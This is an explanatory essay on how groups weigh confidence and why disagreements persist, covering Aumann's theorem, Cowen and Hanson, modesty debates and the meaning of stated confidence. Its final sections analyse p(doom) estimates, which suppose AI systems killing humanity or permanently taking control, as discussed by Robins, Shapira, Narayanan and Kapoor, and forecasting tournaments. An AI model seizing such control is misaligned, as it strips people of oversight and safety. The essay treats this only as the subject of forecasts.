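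A group that settles on an answer too early can miss a better one. Suppose the usual treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one would cure 60%. There is a 17% chance that the new treatment will cure four or fewer of its first ten patients and so look worse. If every doctor then abandons it, nobody will discover the mistake. If one stubborn doctor tries it on another 100 patients, there is a 97% chance that more than half will recover. But if the new treatment actually cures only 40%, about ten fewer of those 100 patients will recover than would have with the usual treatment.

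Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks concluded in 2011 that a way of learning that serves individuals badly can serve a group well, and vice versa. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, a later simulation study, found a similar result for another kind of stubbornness. Groups of simulated learners who favoured evidence for their existing views did better than unbiased groups, though under some conditions the bias split the group into opposing camps.

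These arguments support tolerating overconfident people, as one reader of Sabien's essay on overconfidence had wanted, but not following them. The stubborn doctor helps because the others keep using the treatment that looks better to them. If the doctor's certainty persuaded the others, the group would again be testing only one treatment. The benefit also depends on the doctor collecting new evidence and reporting it honestly, which someone who keeps insisting that Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't do.

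### When confidence deserves extra weight

In the earlier group of five, the best member is right 90% of the time, each of the others 60%, and an equal vote 79%. Following whoever sounds surest beats the vote only if that person has at least a 62% chance of being the best member. When confidence has nothing to do with skill, that chance is 20%, and a group that follows its surest member is right only 66% of the time.

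Following the most confident member should work better when members have no reason to bluff, and when they write down their answers and confidence before anyone speaks. Writing first keeps members from matching or picking up each other's confidence during the discussion, and it preserves the independence that voting depends on. The French mathematician Condorcet proposed in 1785 that a majority of enough independent voters, each somewhat better than chance, is almost certain to be right. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) point out in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* that real groups often fall short of this. Groups also often exchange opinions before they decide.

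A group that makes many similar decisions can also learn how often each member is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose that Ana has been right 70% of the time when she says "definitely", and Ben 80% of the time when he says "I think". By the formula for ideal weights, his hedged opinion deserves about 1.6 times the weight of her firm one. These records help the group correct for habits of speech and differences in skill, but they can still mislead on questions that nearly everyone gets wrong.

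When a group has no such records and its members may differ greatly in skill, an equal vote is often safer. It will sometimes overrule the one person who knows the answer, but the group doesn't have to guess who that person is.

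## What a gap in stated confidence shows about a disagreement

Ana says she is 95% sure that a restaurant is open, and Ben says he is 60% sure. They both want lunch and respect each other's judgment, but after talking for ten minutes they are still 35 points apart. Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem seems to imply that at least one of them is making a mistake.

### Why rational people should not agree to disagree

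The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must have the same credence in a claim if they meet three conditions:

- They are Bayesians, meaning that they update their credences by Bayes' rule on everything they learn.
- They have common priors, meaning that they would believe the same things if they had the same information.
- Their credences are common knowledge. Each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

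Two rational people with the same prior can't differ once their estimates are common knowledge, even if they never tell each other their reasons. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) explains why with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is five years old and Mary thinks it is three, and that an onlooker shares their prior but knows only that they hold these estimates. If John is rational, he must have a good reason for saying five, so the onlooker should say five too. By the same reasoning, the onlooker should say three because Mary does. The onlooker can't say both, so John and Mary can't both be rational.

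Ana and Ben can use each other's numbers in the same way. Suppose they both start at 50%, and each then gets one independent clue. Ana's clue takes her to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and Ben's takes him to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. After exchanging numbers, they can multiply the odds to get 8 to 3, or 73%, which is above the 60% midpoint. The combined estimate can also fall outside the range of their two numbers. If each had said 70%, both should have moved to 84%, because each would have learned of a second clue pointing the same way.

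Real people aren't ideal Bayesians, but Cowen and Hanson report that similar results hold even if John and Mary have limited powers of calculation and each is slightly unsure that the other is honest. They also don't need exact figures, because if it is common knowledge that John's estimate is at least as high as Mary's, the two must be equal. Another result is that Mary shouldn't be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given. In real arguments people can usually predict this easily, which suggests that they aren't learning all they could from each other.

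### Thinking that you reason better

The theorem requires common priors. Two people with different priors can disagree forever without breaking any rule of probability, so Cowen and Hanson ask where different priors might come from. DNA has too little room to encode opinions on everything people later argue about, but it could encode the belief that you reason better than others. Mood, framing and chance all influence people's opinions, and two people who each trust their own conclusions over everyone else's will both keep opinions they picked up by accident.

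John may admit that if he had been born as Mary, he would have thought Mary was the better reasoner. In that case, his high opinion of himself depends on who he happens to be, not on anything that would make him more accurate, such as good eyesight.

People object to this kind of self-favouring belief in others, as when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest or an administrator favours his own son for a school award. Yet in a survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest, meaning that people break standards of reasoning they expect others to follow. They think most people sincerely believe what they say but deceive themselves about why they believe it.

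Cowen and Hanson also argue that very few people escape this. If one in 10,000 of two billion people sought only the truth and applied the theory properly, and everyone had 100 long conversations with randomly chosen people, about 1,000 pairs should by now have found each other and stopped having dishonest disagreements. They know of no such pairs, apart from some cult-like relationships. But they didn't survey anyone, and a pair who agreed about everything might not attract much attention.

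Cowen and Hanson's argument is stronger for groups than for individuals. The survey suggests that many professors overrate themselves, but it doesn't identify which ones, and a professor who has good evidence of her own ability doesn't violate any standard by relying on it. Cowen and Hanson answer that self-deceived people can also nearly always point to some evidence, such as a project that went well. So the question is whether people can tell good evidence of their own judgment from evidence that only flatters them.

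### The dispute over modesty

In "Against Modest Epistemology", another chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion some people draw from it, that they should be modest and move towards the views of the majority or the experts whenever they disagree with them. He points out that ideal Bayesians agree because each tries to be right using everything they know, not because they try to agree. What they know includes facts about their own reasoning, so someone who has practised avoiding common errors should count that practice as evidence, rather than treat themselves as just another person who thinks well of their own judgment.

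A defender of modesty will say that any crank could claim the same. Yudkowsky replies that dreamers often think they are awake. If you considered only that you think you are awake, you would have to put the chance that you are right at about 67%, by his rough figures. You have much better evidence than that, even though a dreamer might claim to have it too. He adds that consistently modest people would have to adopt humanity's average opinion on whether God exists, and the person he put this to refused to do so.

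Yudkowsky defers to some people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs (the mistake of continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it). A colleague understood his reasons but still disagreed, and wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. His lesson failed badly. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he has since hesitated to disagree with her. He thinks each person has to earn this kind of deference individually.

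Yudkowsky is right that nobody should throw away evidence about their own judgment, but some of this evidence is weak. Suppose that 80% of good judges would say they had studied bias and learned to avoid it, and so would 60% of poor ones. If you started with a 50% chance of being a good judge, being able to say this would raise it only to 57%. A record of scored forecasts would be much stronger evidence. One reader suggested that Yudkowsky enter a forecasting tournament, because careful averages of many people's forecasts beat almost every individual. Another answered that some forecasters outperform the average participant year after year, and that they would be wrong to treat themselves as average.

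Some of this dispute goes away if people keep two separate estimates. Your own impression is what you would believe from your reasoning alone. Your all-things-considered belief also allows for what others think and for your fallibility. The all-things-considered belief is normally the better one to act on, but your own impression is often more useful to other people because it gives them information they don't already have.

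Mistaking an estimate that already includes someone else's opinion for an independent impression can mislead a group. Suppose Ben's own impression is 40%, but he hears Ana say 80%, combines the two correctly and announces 73%. A third colleague, who also started at 50%, takes the 80% and 73% for independent opinions. She multiplies the odds and gets 91%, although the evidence supports only 73%, because she has counted Ana's evidence twice.

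### Stated confidence is not credence

Aumann's theorem is about credences, but people in an argument usually hear only stated confidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a credence of 60% that the restaurant is open, but she says "definitely" and he says "maybe". Someone offers each of them a ticket that costs £7 and pays £10 if it is open. The ticket is worth £6 on average to both of them, so both should refuse it. They sound as if they disagree, but their credences are the same, so there is no disagreement for the theorem to rule out.

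Suppose Ana's credence is 90% and Ben's is 55%, but both say "probably". The ticket is worth £9 to her and £5.50 to him, so she should buy it and he should refuse. A colleague who heard only their words would say they argued in the first case and agreed in this one.

Cowen and Hanson argue that if John and Mary each see only a small chance that the other is insincere or means something different, they can rationally differ only slightly. In ordinary conversation, though, that chance is often large. People read words such as "possible" very differently, and most contestants in the Munich interviews exaggerated to employers. Cowen and Hanson doubt that insincerity explains much, because people feel that they believe what they say. But someone can sincerely believe that a restaurant is open and still choose "definitely" over "probably" for effect. A lasting gap in stated confidence therefore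 doesn't show that anyone has reasoned badly.

The table lists six things that could separate Ana's 95% from Ben's 60%.

| What differs | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Ana has phoned the restaurant. | Each says what they know. |
| Priors | Ana assumes that most restaurants open on Mondays, and Ben doesn't. | Each says what they would expect of a restaurant they knew nothing about. |
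| Meaning | Ana means open for coffee, and Ben means open for lunch. | They agree on what would prove each of them right. |
| Deference | Ben has lowered his number because other colleagues are doubtful. | Each gives their own impression as well. |
| Status | Ana wants to choose the restaurant, and Ben is new and fears a rebuke for sounding too sure. | Someone asks them in private and rewards accuracy. |
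| Allegiance | Ana's friend owns the restaurant, and she is showing support. | Someone offers them a bet. |

Several of these can operate at once. Suppose Ana's own impression is 80%, but she says "95%" to get her way. Ben's own impression is 75%. He lowers it to 65% out of respect for his colleagues' doubts, then says "60%" to be safe. Of the 35 points between them, 15 come from her exaggeration, 10 from his deference and 5 from his caution. Only the remaining 5 come from what they think about the restaurant, and exchanging evidence about it would directly address only those 5.

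### Why some gaps feel larger than others

People also misjudge the size of a disagreement when they know exactly what the other person believes. In *Are Disagreements Just Differences in Beliefs?* (Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, 2024), 60 people rated six claims on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They then saw where 18 other people supposedly stood on the same scale and rated how much they disagreed with each. If disagreement were only the distance between two beliefs, people would rate a 24-point gap as the same amount of disagreement anywhere on the scale.

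How much people felt they disagreed with someone depended heavily on the distance between their positions on the scale. People with extreme beliefs reported more agreement with those close to them and more disagreement with those far away. At equal distances, people felt they disagreed more with someone closer to the middle of the scale than they were, and less with someone on their own side who was more extreme.

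A second experiment with another 60 people used beliefs stated in words, such as "It is definitely true that". How much people felt they disagreed with someone helped predict how warm, competent or biased they thought that person was, even after the researchers controlled for the distance between the two people's beliefs.

Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, then ran a larger study with 238 people and claims about science, religion, politics or morality. Including the extremity of a participant's own belief again clearly improved predictions of how much they felt they disagreed, and it also improved predictions of social judgments, such as whether the other person had considered the facts carefully. Direction added much less and made no reliable difference to the social judgments.

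The researchers suggest three possible reasons. People may treat an extreme view on a subject such as vaccines as a clue to someone's views on many other subjects, and react to that whole outlook. They may take disagreement as a sign that someone belongs to the other side, which would explain why they are lenient towards allies whose views are more extreme than their own. And they may be more likely to think a question has a single right answer when someone holds an extreme view on it, and to see it as a matter of taste when the view is moderate. The experiments didn't test these explanations, and the participants were rating strangers they would never meet.

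Ana and Ben may therefore give different answers when asked how much they disagree, even though they are 35 points apart. Feeling that an opponent is far away partly reflects how extreme one's own view is.

### Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe

Public estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence show how much a single number can leave out. Some people think AI systems more capable than humans could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. People who discuss this often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to either outcome. Answers range from almost zero to above 90%.

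Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives two numbers and explains how he got from one to the other. In 2025, as a mathematics student, he had worked through a list of claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as that powerful AI isn't coming soon or that developers will be able to stop a dangerous system. He gave each claim a probability and combined them, which produced a chance of doom of about 37.5%. That was his own impression. He thought it far too high and made three adjustments:

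- He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of humanity's end had all failed.
- He multiplied it by 0.2 because superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, thought the risk was tiny.
- He multiplied it by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed unworried.

Robins put his result, 3.38%, in his title. Liron Shapira, the podcast host who had drawn up the list, gave his own estimate as roughly 50%. Their own impressions were only about 12 points apart. Most of the gap that a reader would see from the title alone came from Robins's deference to other people and to history.

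Robins called his three multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. The same three numbers would have given 5.1% if he had applied them to the odds.

By August 2026 his own impression had risen to 42.2%. He had also dropped two of the adjustments. He now thought that insiders could miss a danger or go ahead in spite of it, and that humanity's survival so far was poor evidence, because nobody would be here to notice if it had died out. For the superforecasters, he took a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to their median estimate of 0.88% and 40% to his own:

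0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.2% = 17.4%

Robins's stated number had risen about fivefold, but his view of AI had changed much less. With the old adjustments, his new argument would have given 3.8%. He says that most of the increase came from the change in method, and that his choice of weight was largely arbitrary. His averaging method matters as much as the weight. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same 60% and 40% weights, would have given about 5%. The two decimal places in "17.42%" suggest more precision than the method can support, though Robins warns readers that the figure is very uncertain.

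People who quote a p(doom) may be talking about different events. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the term can refer to the next ten years, the next two hundred, or what would follow if someone built a superintelligence. One reader of the essay imagines two people who both think AI will very probably take control without killing everyone. The one who counts this as doom says "90%", the one who counts only extinction says "5%", and the two could argue without noticing that they expect the same future.

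The form of the question can also change the answer. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* discusses a millionfold difference between the public's answers when given as percentages and when given as odds. Forecasters should be less affected because they are more used to small probabilities, but the commenter notes that even a much smaller effect would change forecasters' estimates enormously.

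### Whether such numbers mean anything

*Stop talking about p(doom)* also argues that the term has become a password among people who worry about AI, and that many of them give a high number to show that they belong. That would fit the allegiance view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same charge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Neither piece measures whether people do this. Researchers could test it by asking the same people for their estimates publicly and anonymously, and comparing the numbers. A low number could also be a signal, since it may make a speaker look level-headed.

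Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would stand even if everyone were sincere. They argue that forecasters can only guess at the risk of extinction by AI, because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and records of smaller impacts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

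A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate the risk of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that judges would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to confidently tell the two apart by Brier score. They also doubt that audiences take in the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

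A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting site, defended the numbers in a reply, arguing that everyone who talks about policy makes claims about the future and that a word such as "negligible" is a vaguer estimate. They added that numbers let people see how a view changes over time and which events would change it. In their example, one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will cut off the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the catastrophe risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second already expects such an attack and would barely change their estimate.

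The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to an estimate of one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what this person claims. But that supports the defence, because nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had said "very unlikely".

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that a bare number can't justify a costly law. Their argument is about policy, and they don't object to forecasting as research. Two people can still use such numbers to find out where they disagree, as long as each explains what their number refers to and how they arrived at it.

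### Practices that separate the parts

A bet tests whether people believe what they say. If Ana is really 80% confident that the restaurant is open and Ben is 40% confident, she should be willing to pay 75p for a ticket worth £1 if it is open, and he should be willing to sell one for 45p. A colleague could buy Ben's ticket, sell it to Ana and keep 30p at their expense whatever happens. As Cowen and Hanson note, a group can be sure of avoiding such losses only if all its members offer the same odds.

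Money can narrow a gap in stated confidence by discouraging people from saying things for effect, as it did in the payment experiments with Democrats and Republicans, though it narrowed the gap less on heated topics. Bets don't reveal people's own impressions, because a sensible bettor also considers what others think. Bets on extinction also work badly, because no one could collect if it happened.

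Scored forecasts show whose judgment deserves weight, if the questions resolve in time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since scored the 169 participants on 38 short-term questions. According to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so the scores give no simple reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risk. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute says that questions resolving by 2030 should help show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from others in their views about long-term risks.

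A forecaster can state both numbers in one sentence, such as "My own argument gives 42%, and I say 17% because good forecasters disagree with me." Listeners then know which part to challenge. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a recorded debate from July 2025, Shapira went through Robins's estimate one claim at a time and then questioned his three adjustments. Robins moved from about 3% to 8% when he revised the adjustments. The format revealed which part of the estimate had been weak, though one person's change of mind on his opponent's show isn't evidence that the new number was better.

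Scientists have a more formal version, adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed scholars who had completed one. They usually came away with a deeper understanding of the problem, but neither side had clearly won. The survey left out abandoned collaborations, so it probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

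The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. After two months of work on the question in 2023, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as a catastrophe, so it excluded a world in which AI took power but kept billions of people alive. One participant later said that his p(doom) was 20% to 30%, but that he put literal extinction below 5%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in outlook that went beyond AI. The 2022 tournament had also changed few minds, although it paid people for persuading others.

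Opponents may get further by asking about a smaller, clearly defined event. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters gave only a 0.88% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by the same date, which Robins describes as substantially lower than the experts' estimates. The two groups broadly agree that AI will probably do serious harm, but disagree about how likely such harm is to grow into a catastrophe. A superforecaster who holds both median views would put that chance at little more than 1%.
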